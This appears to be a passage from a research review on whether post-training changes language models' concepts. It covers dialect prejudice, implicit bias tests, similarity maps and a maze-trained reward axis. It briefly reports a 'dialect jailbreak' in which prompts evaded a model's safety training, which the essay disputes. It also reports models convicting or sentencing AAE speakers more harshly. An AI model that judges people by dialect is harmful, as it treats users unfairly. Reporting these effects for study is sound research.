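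Chaudhury replaced one layer's activations in the base model with the Instruct model's and measured how much this margin grew. It grew most when the replaced layer was around layer 8 of 16, and little when the layer was early or late. Four components of the Instruct model's activations reproduced nearly all of the effect.

Chaudhury concludes that preference training acts through a small part of the network, but the results for the late layers make this doubtful. If a patch replaces everything a layer passes on, patching the last layer should make the base model behave almost exactly like the Instruct model. A small effect there would mean that the Instruct model favours the preferred answers only slightly more than the base model does. The large effect in the middle layers might then come from mixing the two models' activations, which doesn't happen when either model runs on its own. Chaudhury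 also notes that the results may not hold for other models or data.

### Training that reuses an existing axis

Besides correcting concepts or changing only outputs, training may reuse an existing representation by connecting something new to it without changing it. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) present evidence of this in *How's it going?*, using a task they designed to have as little meaning as possible.

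Researchers trained language models to move around a maze made of emotionally neutral emoji. One emoji brought a reward, another brought a punishment and a third marked the ordinary path. After training, the researchers averaged the activations for moves that led to each outcome and subtracted the averages for the other outcomes. This gave one vector for reward and one for punishment.

The researchers then tried the vectors on tasks unrelated to mazes. Steering with the punishment vector made models report that things were going badly for them, refuse requests, express uncertainty and repeatedly abandon their lines of reasoning. The vector also promoted words for failure and impossibility and aligned with negative emotion concepts. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes similar concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet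 4.5. The reward vector had the opposite effects to the punishment vector.

The vectors also worked in models that had never seen the maze, and similar effects appeared in models with no post-training. Han and colleagues conclude that the maze training "recruited, rather than created" an axis that already represented how well the system was doing relative to its goals. They call this functional welfare but don't claim that models experience anything. The effects persisted when the rewarded emoji was swapped, so they didn't come from associations with a particular symbol. They also held across model families, sizes and reinforcement learning algorithms.

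The reward and punishment vectors point in nearly opposite directions, but the method builds in some opposition. If the three outcomes' average activations were equally far apart, subtracting the other two averages from each would give vectors with a cosine of −0.5. Subtracting only the ordinary path's average from the reward and punishment averages would instead give +0.5. Han and colleagues also tried this, and the vectors still pointed in opposing directions, so the subtraction alone doesn't explain the opposition.

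An outside replication by davidafrica, in *functional-wellbeing*, found a cosine of −0.86 in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and −0.54 in one with 4 billion. The second figure is close to what equal spacing would produce, so it is weak evidence on its own. In Llama 3.1 8B the cosine was +0.09, but that model never mastered the maze. The larger Qwen's cosine was also positive early in training, at +0.15. The axis may become involved only once a model has learned to succeed.

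That would help explain why most of the effects Han and colleagues found remained when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Reward may not be essential, and learning to reach a goal by any method might be enough to connect the goal to the axis.

Feedback against insults could work this way. The model might keep its old category of insults, and training might connect it to the "going badly" end of the axis, which would then steer the model away from writing them. This differs from a disconnection because it adds a link instead of weakening one. Since the axis also influences refusal and expressed uncertainty, training against insults might make a model more hesitant about unrelated requests, which would not be expected from word avoidance.

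The analogy with insults is uncertain because the emoji had no relevant meaning before training, whereas a base model already encodes a great deal about insults, including that they hurt people. Training might strengthen those connections without involving a general axis. Steering with a vector also doesn't establish that the model uses it to select moves. If it does, removing the axis from a trained model should make it worse at the maze.

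### Whether models learned the feedback they received

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) tried to compare what a model had learned with the exact feedback it was given. They trained three tiny models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews positively. The reward came from a list of words that people had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), so they could compare the model with the feedback word by word.

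The researchers trained probes on the sparse autoencoder features of the layers that had changed most, then used them to estimate the reward implied by the model's activations for each word. The estimates matched the word list's ranking poorly. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the three models scored 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09, and only the last was statistically significant. The probes were better at telling positive words from negative ones, giving the correct sign for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. One of the errors was "precious", which the list rates at 2.7 but the probe estimated at −0.81.

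In a second set of experiments, Marks and colleagues used DPO to train models to be either helpful or toxic. Probes that only had to separate positive from negative feedback were at least 99.8% accurate. A base model can already distinguish kind answers from cruel ones, so this accuracy doesn't show that the feedback taught the distinction without a comparison to a probe trained on the model from before the feedback. The paper's baseline for the word ratings was an untrained probe, which is a less useful comparison.

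The estimates were closer to the ratings for words that the trained model wrote more often. This makes sense for reinforcement learning, which rewards only what a model writes. If a model never uses a certain insult during training, raters can't mark it down, and the model's treatment of it depends on how well the model generalises from other insults.

### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they examine different concepts. Predicting ordinary text probably requires a model to keep track of what is true, so a usable truthfulness direction may already exist before post-training. Assistant-style refusals are much rarer in that text, so more of the representation of refusal has to form during post-training.

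Supervised fine-tuning changed models more than reinforcement learning did in both the Tülu pipeline and the study by Elcock and colleagues, but the two methods also differed in other ways. In the Tülu pipeline, supervised fine-tuning came first, when there was most to change. In the study by Elcock and colleagues, only reinforcement learning included a penalty on drift. When they added such a penalty to supervised fine-tuning in two models, the strongest setting cut the average behavioural shift from 4.68 points to 2.29. So about half of the drift in those models depended on the missing penalty rather than on learning from demonstrations.

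Post-training changes some layers more than others. In the Tülu models, the match between stages dropped after layer 14 and stayed lower until about layer 22. A researcher studying layer 12 and another studying layer 18 of the same model could therefore disagree about whether post-training had preserved its concepts. How researchers choose layers can also bias the result. Elcock and colleagues chose the layer where each concept was easiest to separate, while Marks and colleagues chose the layers whose weights had changed most.

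Researchers use different tests for whether two models share a direction, and these tests can give conflicting results. If post-training rotated all of a model's activations together, every direction would have a low cosine similarity with its old version, and steering with the old version would fail, yet the model would group tokens exactly as before. Fine-tuning is unlikely to do anything so extreme. In one real case, the base model's refusal direction looked almost unrelated to the supervised model's, but adding it still produced refusals.

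Even with better agreement on these choices, changes in a concept's boundary would be hard to see. Du and colleagues deliberately used simple, unambiguous statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. Two models could agree on all of these and still classify half-truths quite differently.

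## Tests that remove the cues a model was trained on: dialect and race

A tester who can't see inside a model can still learn something about its categories by changing one feature of a question at a time, such as how it signals race. Raters readily mark down answers that disparage Black people by name, so feedback has probably taught models a lot about questions that mention race. The tester can replace the mention with dialect that signals race. The model's answers should stay fair if training corrected its stereotypes, but they may not if training only made it careful around the word "Black".

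### The matched-guise method

Sociolinguists introduced the matched-guise test in 1960. People hear the same passage in two languages or accents and then judge the speakers. Since the content is the same, any difference in the judgements comes from the way of speaking.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the test for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They used 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They also used 2,000 unmatched tweets, split between the two dialects, because what people write about also varies with dialect.

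The researchers put each tweet into an unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be", and recorded the probability the model gave to each of a list of adjectives. With $n$ pairs of tweets, the score for an adjective $x$ is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(x \mid \text{AAE tweet } i)}{p(x \mid \text{standard tweet } i)}$$

For example, if the model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.0012 after the AAE tweet and 0.0010 after the standard one (these numbers are invented), the pair contributes log 1.2, or about 0.18. If "intelligent" gets 0.0008 and 0.0010, the pair contributes log 0.8, or about −0.22. The researchers averaged these values over all the pairs and several wordings of the sentence. A positive average means that the model links the adjective more with AAE.

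The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies from 1933 to 1969 in which American students picked words to describe ethnic groups. A 2012 study collected ratings of how favourable each word is, on a scale from −2 to 2, with "cruel" at −1.81 and "brilliant" at 1.86. Hofmann and colleagues averaged the ratings of the five adjectives that a model linked most strongly with AAE, giving more weight to stronger links. They then repeated the test with words such as "Black" and "white" in place of the tweets.

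### From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5

To see what feedback had changed, the researchers compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top adjectives, race named | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Favourability, race named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Top adjectives, dialect only | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
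| Favourability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

(The journal version prints the first favourability figure without its minus sign, but only the negative value fits the reported test statistic.)

The stereotypes became much more favourable when the prompt named race, but did not improve significantly when only dialect signalled it. The comparison used nine prompts, so it could have missed an improvement of about half a point, but not one as large as the one for named race.

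When a prompt names the group, GPT-3.5 links Black people with brilliance more than it does white people. A model with no stereotypes would have no reason to do this, so the pattern fits a learned habit of praise better than a corrected view.

The researchers also tested Appalachian English and garbled text, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialect nor one against irregular spelling could explain the results.

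Comparing these two models doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback, because GPT-3.5 also had a newer base model, trained on code as well as more recent text, and went through supervised fine-tuning. Any of these differences could have changed its stereotypes. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, argued that the comparison does isolate the effect of human feedback.

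### Jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether dialect affected decisions about people, using 12 models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. The models linked AAE least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. Overall, a job with a 0.1 higher AAE score was about 0.8 points lower in prestige on a scale from 1 to 9.

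However, we can't learn much about feedback from that result, because the clear relationship with prestige comes from models that had no human feedback. For GPT-3.5 alone, the slope was about a ninth as steep and not statistically significant, partly because the model strongly linked AAE with music and entertainment. The researchers couldn't run this analysis on GPT-4.

The imaginary trials provide stronger evidence. In each trial, the models had only a tweet by the defendant to judge from. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7% for tweets in AAE and 62.1% for tweets in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of AAE cases and 22.8% of standard English cases. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both showed these differences. The test shows that the prejudice can affect the models' decisions as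 well as the adjectives they choose, although no court would decide a case on a tweet.

### Feedback on a single base model

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) avoided the main problem with comparing GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 by starting from one base model. In *Aligning to What?*, they trained copies of Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preference data. They used DPO, ORPO and RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of other answers to the same prompt. They then ran the matched-guise test on each copy.

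They reported average scores for unfavourable and favourable traits. The unfavourable score minus the favourable score is a simple measure of prejudice. It is zero if a model links both kinds of trait equally with Black people or AAE.

| Model | Dialect only | Race named |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.123 | 0.176 |
| After DPO | 0.313 | 0.243 |
| After ORPO | 0.235 | −0.141 |
| After RLOO | 0.145 | 0.144 |
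| Meta's Instruct version | 0.181 | 0.178 |

By this measure, dialect prejudice rose under every method, though only slightly under RLOO. The results for named race were mixed. In a 2024 workshop abstract, also titled *Aligning to What?*, the researchers concluded that in most cases RLHF left both kinds of bias relatively unchanged or made them worse.

These results only partly confirm those of Hofmann and colleagues. Dialect prejudice again persisted, but the scores for named race did not show the large improvement they found, even in Meta's much more heavily trained Instruct version. The named-race scores are noisy because they depend on a handful of words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian".

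The training was also weak. Barnhart and colleagues scored 1,000 answers from each model with two reward models. DPO raised both scores a little, while ORPO and RLOO left one score almost unchanged and lowered the other. It isn't surprising that methods that barely improved reward scores also failed to reduce prejudice. Meta's version scored far higher on both, which makes its result more informative, but Meta's training differed in many other ways.

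### Stereotypes in models that pass bias tests

Changing the task, like using dialect, can get around a model's caution. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the task but kept the group's name in the prompt. GPT-4 did well on standard tests of bias. When a question gave too little information to choose between two people, 98% of its answers correctly stated that there wasn't enough information.

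The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other post-trained models a version of the Implicit Association Test. In the human test, people sort words as fast as they can, and they tend to be quicker when a pairing matches a stereotype. The version for language models measures choices instead of speed. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (Jessica, 2024) reproduces a prompt in which the model has to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after words such as "home", "wedding" and "management".

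The score adds the shares of the two groups' words that fit the stereotype and subtracts 1, so 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. In one test, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to girls, five of them arts or humanities, and seven to boys, five of them sciences or mathematics. Its score was $5/7 + 5/7 - 1 \approx 0.43$. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", for a score of 1.

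Across more than 33,000 prompts, the models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. Their decisions were also biased, though less strongly. After GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, it was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for a secretary's job and the white candidate for an executive one. The models refused about 20% of the decision prompts and none of the word-list prompts.

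The perfect score on "black" and "white" probably exaggerates the racial bias, because both words are also colours, and English has long used black to mean bad and white to mean good. Names of African origin produced a smaller effect. Like the Political Compass Test, the prompt offers no neutral answer. The study also has no base models for comparison, so it can't show what post-training did to these associations.

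It does show that naming a group is not enough to make a model avoid stereotypes. GPT-4 avoided them when a question looked like a test of prejudice, but not when it looked like a word game.

### Dialect and named identity in newer models

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared two ways users might reveal who they are. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete 2,219 sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user gave a short biography, for example that he was a Black man and a sales executive. In others, the instruction was in AAE, Singlish (Singaporean English) or standard English, with no biography.

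Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete 1,743 sentences, but it refused outright in only 38 of these cases. In the rest it evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. It did so 630 times for the user who said he was Black and 116 times for the AAE instruction. Haq and Saldías call this drop a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training.

The name isn't justified for AAE, because Standard English with no biography produced 95 evasions, only slightly fewer than AAE did. The white and Singaporean biographies together produced 848, or about 19% of their prompts, so giving any biography seems to have caused many of the evasions. The rate was higher for the Black biography, at 28%, which is evidence that naming race matters too.

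Haq and Saldías also compared the negativity of the answers with that of the original Wikipedia text. When the instructions included a biography, the Black user got slightly less negative answers than the white user. When they didn't, AAE got slightly more negative answers than standard English. This fits the idea that the model is careful only when the user states his race, but the differences were 0.005 and 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each dialect also had only one instruction, so the effects could come from that particular wording.

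Naming a group can make a model more biased against it. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) described two writers to ten models, one using standard German and the other a dialect such as Bavarian. They either named the dialect or showed a sample of it. Among the tests where the two conditions differed significantly, naming the dialect produced more bias in 70% of the word-association tests and 88% of the decision tests.

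GPT-5 Mini, the newest model in that study, almost always assigned words such as "illiterate" to the dialect writer, scoring 0.98 when the prompt named the dialect and 1.0 when it showed a sample. Spelling mistakes don't explain this bias, because when the researchers distorted about half the words in a standard German text, the models showed less bias against it than against dialect on every trait except friendliness.

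Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found a more mixed effect for AAE. They had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate matched tweets on 12 traits. Labelling the dialect reduced bias in Llama and DeepSeek when the models rated one tweet at a time. When DeepSeek and the GPT model rated both versions together, the label increased bias. Even without a label, rating both versions together increased bias, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek.

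The German results suggest that a model's caution is limited to the groups its feedback dealt with. Developers have worked hard on racism and probably much less on prejudice against Bavarians. A model that had learned not to guess people's education from their dialect would have treated both groups better. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so current models may behave differently.

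### Missing examples or an uncorrected concept

There are two main explanations for why dialect prejudice survives. Feedback may have taught models a rule about questions that name race without changing their association between AAE and laziness. Or feedback may be able to correct that association but has not included the examples needed. Hofmann and colleagues note that common feedback datasets contain nothing that would train a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Haq and Saldías cite estimates that AAE makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major pre-training datasets, and that reward models often score AAE text lower.

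If a model judges AAE speakers by first inferring that they are Black, correcting its view of Black people should also have corrected its view of AAE speakers, even without any dialect in the feedback. Missing examples then can't be the whole explanation. But the model may link AAE with laziness directly, which it could learn from the mocking imitations of AAE in web text. Feedback could then completely correct a racial stereotype and leave the prejudice about dialect unchanged.

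To add the missing dialect, Barnhart and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate 74,806 feedback dialogues into AAE, then trained Llama 3 on them with DPO. The model came to link traits and jobs in general somewhat more with AAE, but the overall pattern of prejudice remained. This is a weak test of the missing-examples explanation, because the translated dialogues rewarded the model for being helpful and harmless, not for judging AAE speakers fairly.

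Kondapally and colleagues trained for fairness directly by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give both dialect versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. This reduced bias on about half the traits when the model rated tweets separately, though the paper gives conflicting lists of which traits improved. When the model rated the two versions side by side, bias fell on some traits but rose on a larger number. The model seems to have learned a narrow rule about one kind of rating. But the training used supervised labels and only about 1,600 pairs, so training on a larger set of preferences might work better.

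A better experiment would give two copies of one base model equal amounts of preference feedback on the same task, such as describing a person's character. One copy's prompts would name the person's race. The other's would show a matched tweet in AAE or standard English, and raters would prefer descriptions that didn't depend on the dialect. Researchers would then test both copies on tasks that weren't in the feedback, such as verdicts, job choices and side-by-side comparisons. They could also leave some features of AAE, such as "finna" (about to), out of the feedback and use them only in the tests, since Hofmann and colleagues found that each of eight features triggered stereotypes by itself.

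If the problem is missing examples, the copy trained on dialect should become fairer on the new tasks and with the new features, while the copy trained on named race should improve much less. If the model learns only narrow rules from feedback, the copy trained on dialect should describe AAE speakers fairly but still convict them more often. Another copy could test whether broader data or written reasons help the training generalise. All the copies would also need to translate AAE as accurately as before, because a model that had stopped recognising the dialect would pass the fairness tests too.

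Researchers could test whether a model's prejudice against AAE depends on inferring race by finding a direction for race in the base model and removing it while the model reads AAE. If the model then judged the two dialects equally, the prejudice probably depended on that inference. If its judgments still differed, the model probably had a separate prejudice about the dialect, which we would not expect feedback about race to correct.

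## How closely models' concepts match human judgements of similarity

Dialect tests show whether a model misjudges one group of people. Researchers compare a model's concepts with people's across many categories at once by asking which things are alike, a method from psychology. If post-training corrects concepts, a post-trained model's groupings should be closer to people's than its base model's were.

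### From triplets to a map

In a triplet task, someone compares three items, either by judging which of two is more like the third, such as whether a lion is more like a cow or a banjo, or by picking the odd one out. Both versions avoid numerical ratings, which people use in different ways.

One answer reveals little, so an algorithm uses thousands of answers together. It gives each item a position in a space and adjusts the positions until items that people judged more alike are usually closer together. The result is a map of concepts, with animals in one region and musical instruments in another.

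*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared such maps for people and 77 open-weight models. The human map came from an existing dataset in which 12,340 people made 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about pictures of 1,854 objects. The researchers chose 128 of these objects, including a lion and a banjo, and asked each model 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to X: Y or Z?" They built a 30-dimensional map from each model's answers.

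The axes of these maps are arbitrary, so two maps can show the same arrangement but face different ways. A Procrustes comparison shifts, rotates and rescales one map to fit the other as closely as possible. The Procrustes $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the human map that the fitted model map reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat{m}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

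Here $h_i$ is object $i$'s position in the human map, $\hat{m}_i$ is its position in the fitted model map, and $\bar{h}$ is the centre of the human map. If the squared distances from the centre sum to 100 and the squared errors after fitting sum to 55, $R^2$ is 0.45. A perfect match scores 1, while unrelated maps score a little above 0 because rotating the model map to fit the human one always produces some overlap by chance.

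### Instruction-tuned models fit better

Models with instruction tuning (post-training to follow users' requests) matched the human map significantly better than those without it (t = 5.11). Instruction tuning was also the strongest predictor of fit when Studdiford and colleagues accounted for size, architecture and other differences. The best model, a Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.363 before instruction tuning and 0.492 after. The advantage also appeared in a second experiment with 213 emotion words.

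The researchers compared successive versions of models from three families, Instella, OLMo and Llama, to separate the stages of post-training. One row of their results seems mislabelled. It gives "Llama 3.1 8B" a base score of 0.358 and a final score of 0.424, but their full ranking lists those scores under the finished Tülu 3 8B and Meta's separate Instruct model. The table below uses the ranking's names.

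| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning on checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | – |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Tülu 3 8B | – | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.358 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the score by 0.10 on average in the three models with a base score. DPO added another 0.04 on average across all four. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers made almost no difference in two models and undid most of the earlier gain in the third. Preference feedback seems to help a little, but most of the improvement comes before it. More pre-training can help as much as post-training. Instella's score rose from 0.106 to 0.241 between two stages of pre-training, about as much as it gained from all its later training.

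### A better concept or a better test-taker

The model maps come entirely from answers to questions, and base models are bad at answering them. Suppose a base model's concepts would lead it to the human answer 80% of the time, but in half of the trials it picks at random, regardless of the question. It would agree with people only 65% of the time, and its map would be much noisier. Training it to base its answer on the question in every trial would improve the map without changing any concept.

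Some of the scores suggest that this happened. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.104, barely more than a Gemma base model with 270 million parameters (0.092), but its instruction-tuned version scored 0.459. A base model of that size probably distinguishes lions from banjos much better than a score of 0.104 implies. FastText, a much older and simpler system that stores one fixed list of numbers per word, matched human judgements notably well. Studdiford and colleagues took its map directly from those numbers, without prompting it for answers.

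Skill at following instructions can't be the whole explanation, though. Models' scores on an instruction-following test correlated at 0.68 with their fit to the human map, but scores on tests of broad knowledge and reasoning correlated slightly more strongly. GPT-5.4 fitted the human map less well than some open models with much lower benchmark scores, although it should have had no trouble with the question format.

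Looking inside the models helps to separate the explanations. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (*Cat, Rat, Meow*, 2025) tested 32 models on 2,539 word triplets. For each triplet, at least 17 people judged which of two options was more similar to a reference word. The researchers fed the words to each model and checked which option's activations were closer to the reference word's. They counted how often this matched the majority's choice, using each model's best layer. They also asked the instruction-tuned models the question in a prompt.

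Three pairs of models appear in both studies:

| Model | Fit of the map made from answers, base and tuned | Internal agreement with the majority, base and tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.126 and 0.321 | 77% and 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.178 and 0.440 | 77% and 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.104 and 0.459 | 66% and 79% |

The two measures use different words and scales, so the sizes of the changes aren't directly comparable. But the internal representations of the two Gemma base models already agreed with the majority 77% of the time, close to the 82% of an average person, even though the models' answers produced very poor maps. Much of their apparent improvement was probably in how they answered.

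The internal gain in Qwen is harder to dismiss and may be a real change in how the model arranges words. But the base models' low scores look more like a quirk of the family than a weak grasp of words. All four Qwen 2.5 base models, from half a billion to seven billion parameters, scored 66% or 67%, while a much smaller model from another family scored 79%. For example, a few very large activation values can dominate this kind of similarity measure, and training that shrank them would raise the score without rearranging the concepts. Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 81% to 82%.

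An instruction-tuned model's answers can also differ from what it represents internally. The smallest Qwen model's internal representations matched the majority human judgement 80% of the time, but its answers when prompted matched only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Much of the human-like structure in models' concepts probably comes from pre-training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama 3 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and recorded its activations as it was about to name the thing described. The odd one out predicted from these activations matched people's choice in 52% of picture triplets, compared with 43% for FastText and 33% for guessing. The researchers attribute the human-like structure to language prediction alone. If they are right, feedback had relatively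 little to correct, at least for everyday objects.

### Where people disagree

A single human map also hides disagreement. If half of people group tomatoes with fruit and half with vegetables, the map will place tomatoes somewhere in between, where few people would put them.

Linhardt and colleagues tested whether, when people were nearly evenly divided between two words, models also placed both words about equally close to the reference word. The correspondence was weak, with correlations below 0.4 in every model, and it was no stronger in larger models. Some of the models' disagreements with the majority were also systematic. When asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer to "cat", most people chose "meow", but "rat" was closer in the activations of every base model. Neither answer is a mistake, because the question doesn't specify what kind of closeness counts.

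In an influential early study, *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) argued that preference training made this worse. They simulated many different people with 7-billion-parameter models, either by raising the randomness of the output or by giving the models personas. The simulated people named the colour they associated with each of 199 words, and judged which animals or American politicians were most alike.

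No model was as varied as people overall, and models trained on preferences were usually less varied than their counterparts without that training. Human participants were more likely to have several distinct concepts of a politician (estimated probability 0.69) than of an animal (0.43). The models generally did not show this difference.

Preference training had a small effect. It lowered the models' scores on the colour measure by about 0.5, compared with a human score of 15.82. The study also can't show how preference-trained models differ from base models, because only one of its five pairs included a base model, and Murthy and colleagues dropped that model from both tasks for giving too many invalid answers. In addition, a model can be bad at simulating many people but still represent the fact that people disagree.

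In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how a group's answers to a question would be distributed. Across 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on a 100-point scale when people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and tuning made predictions worse on the most divisive questions. The researchers estimated that tuning added 6.46 points, probably because models followed instructions better, and subtracted 1.74 because they concentrated too heavily on a few answers. The researchers took base models' predictions from token probabilities but had tuned models write theirs as percentages, so some of the difference may come from the method.

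The largest recent test favours base models more clearly. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. The researchers gave models transcripts and measured how much probability each model assigned to what the participant did next. Post-trained models predicted people worse than base models in almost every comparison. The average effect of instruction tuning was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen 2 to 0.16 in Qwen 3.5. Post-trained models were also worse at guessing the single most likely response, so overconfidence does not fully explain their worse predictions.

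This seems to contradict the finding that instruction tuning brings models closer to people, but the tests favour different models. Base models learn to continue transcripts, whereas the triplet test requires a usable answer to a question, which instruction tuning trains models to give. Human-like behaviour also includes human errors, so a model that stops making a common mistake in logic will predict people less well, even though its concepts may have improved.

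This loss can be avoided. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's responses in earlier experiments, and it predicted behaviour in new tasks better than its base model did. The effect of further training therefore depends more on what the training rewards than on whether it happens at all. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) similarly found that the same post-training method reduced variety by different amounts depending on the data.

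However, variety of output is different from variety of concepts. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger base models produced more varied text than smaller ones, while larger post-trained models produced less varied text. But Lake and colleagues, as summarised in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), found that alignment can make answers more alike while including more viewpoints in each one. For example, a model that always explains three views of fairness gives repetitive answers without having a narrow concept of fairness.

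### Whose concept counts

If people's concepts differ, a model's concept can be correct only relative to a particular person's or group's concept. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that a common noun has 10 to 30 variants of meaning among people. The average rater, an expert and the user may all mean different things by the same word. Most people would probably say that a whale is more like a shark than like a bat, but a zoologist thinking about ancestry would say it is more like a bat.

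The average rater's judgement is the easiest standard to measure, and preference feedback tends to push models towards it because it pools many people's judgements. This standard is reasonable for deciding what "chair" means, but it can hide the judgements of minorities, including the people an insult is aimed at. Expert usage works as a standard for words like "whale" and "arthritis", and some philosophers hold that experts' usage determines what those words refer to when anyone uses them. There are no comparable experts on insults. A user's own meaning is the best guide to what that user wants, but a forum can't let each commenter decide what counts as abuse.

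The standard should therefore depend on the task, and a model needs to recognise when people use a word differently. Telling the model who the user is probably won't be enough. Binz and colleagues found that adding facts such as age, education and nationality hardly improved predictions of individuals. Hu and colleagues found that models predicted specific groups less well than whole populations, especially groups defined by religious practice, though the study deliberately used questions on which groups differ.

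Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that developers must align an AI system's concepts with ours before they can align its values. A young child may believe that a tall glass holds more juice than a wide one, even after watching someone pour the same juice from one to the other. An adult and that child could both want to share the juice fairly but disagree about who got more. The researchers propose that people and AI systems settle such differences through conversation, as people do with each other.

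Rane and colleagues suggest studying how well people's concepts match each other and using that as the minimum standard for machines. They also want systems to refine their concepts through interaction, but they doubt that RLHF does this, because it works on behaviour. They leave open whether RLHF "encourages the AI to form human-like concepts at all". The triplet study's DPO results are some of the closest evidence so far, but they show only small gains, in answers about everyday objects.

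### From banjos to fairness

Lions and banjos are easy cases because people have seen them or pictures of them and mostly agree about what they are. Even within the 128 objects, Studdiford and colleagues found that models matched people better on more concrete and typical objects, and worse on words with several meanings. "Harm" and "fairness" are harder cases because they are abstract, disputed and have several meanings.

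Instruction tuning also improved the fit for emotion words, which is the best evidence that the results extend beyond objects. But a model could match human similarity judgements of moral words perfectly and still apply those words incorrectly. Similarly, two people can agree that "fairness" is closer to "justice" than to "speed" but disagree about whether a bonus should go to the hardest worker or the poorest one.

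*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models agreed fairly well with people's ratings of individual sentences, but much less well on how the sentences related to each other. Matching individual ratings is therefore also not enough to show that a model's concepts match people's.

Triplets could test a model's concept of harm more directly if they compared events instead of words. For example, a model could be asked whether a mugger cutting a man is more like a surgeon cutting a patient, which is physically similar, or a blackmailer threatening a victim, which is similarly wrong. Many such questions would show whether the model groups events by harm or by surface features. Comparing the activations of a base model and its post-trained version would show whether feedback had changed the grouping.

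## Training experiments: when corrected conduct carries over to new situations

Researchers use similarity tests to describe the concepts a model already has. To see what correction does, they can correct a model's behavior by training it on one kind of situation, then test it in another. If the model has learned something more general than avoiding certain words, it should behave better in the new situation even where those words don't come up.

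Any set of examples fits many general lessons, just as every sum Kripke's adder had done fitted both plus and quus. A 2026 experiment therefore kept the examples the same and varied the lesson.

### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on the same chat transcripts, in which an assistant stated preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. A person might prefer these cheeses because they are affordable, because they are popular in America, or just for their taste, and the transcripts fit all three reasons.

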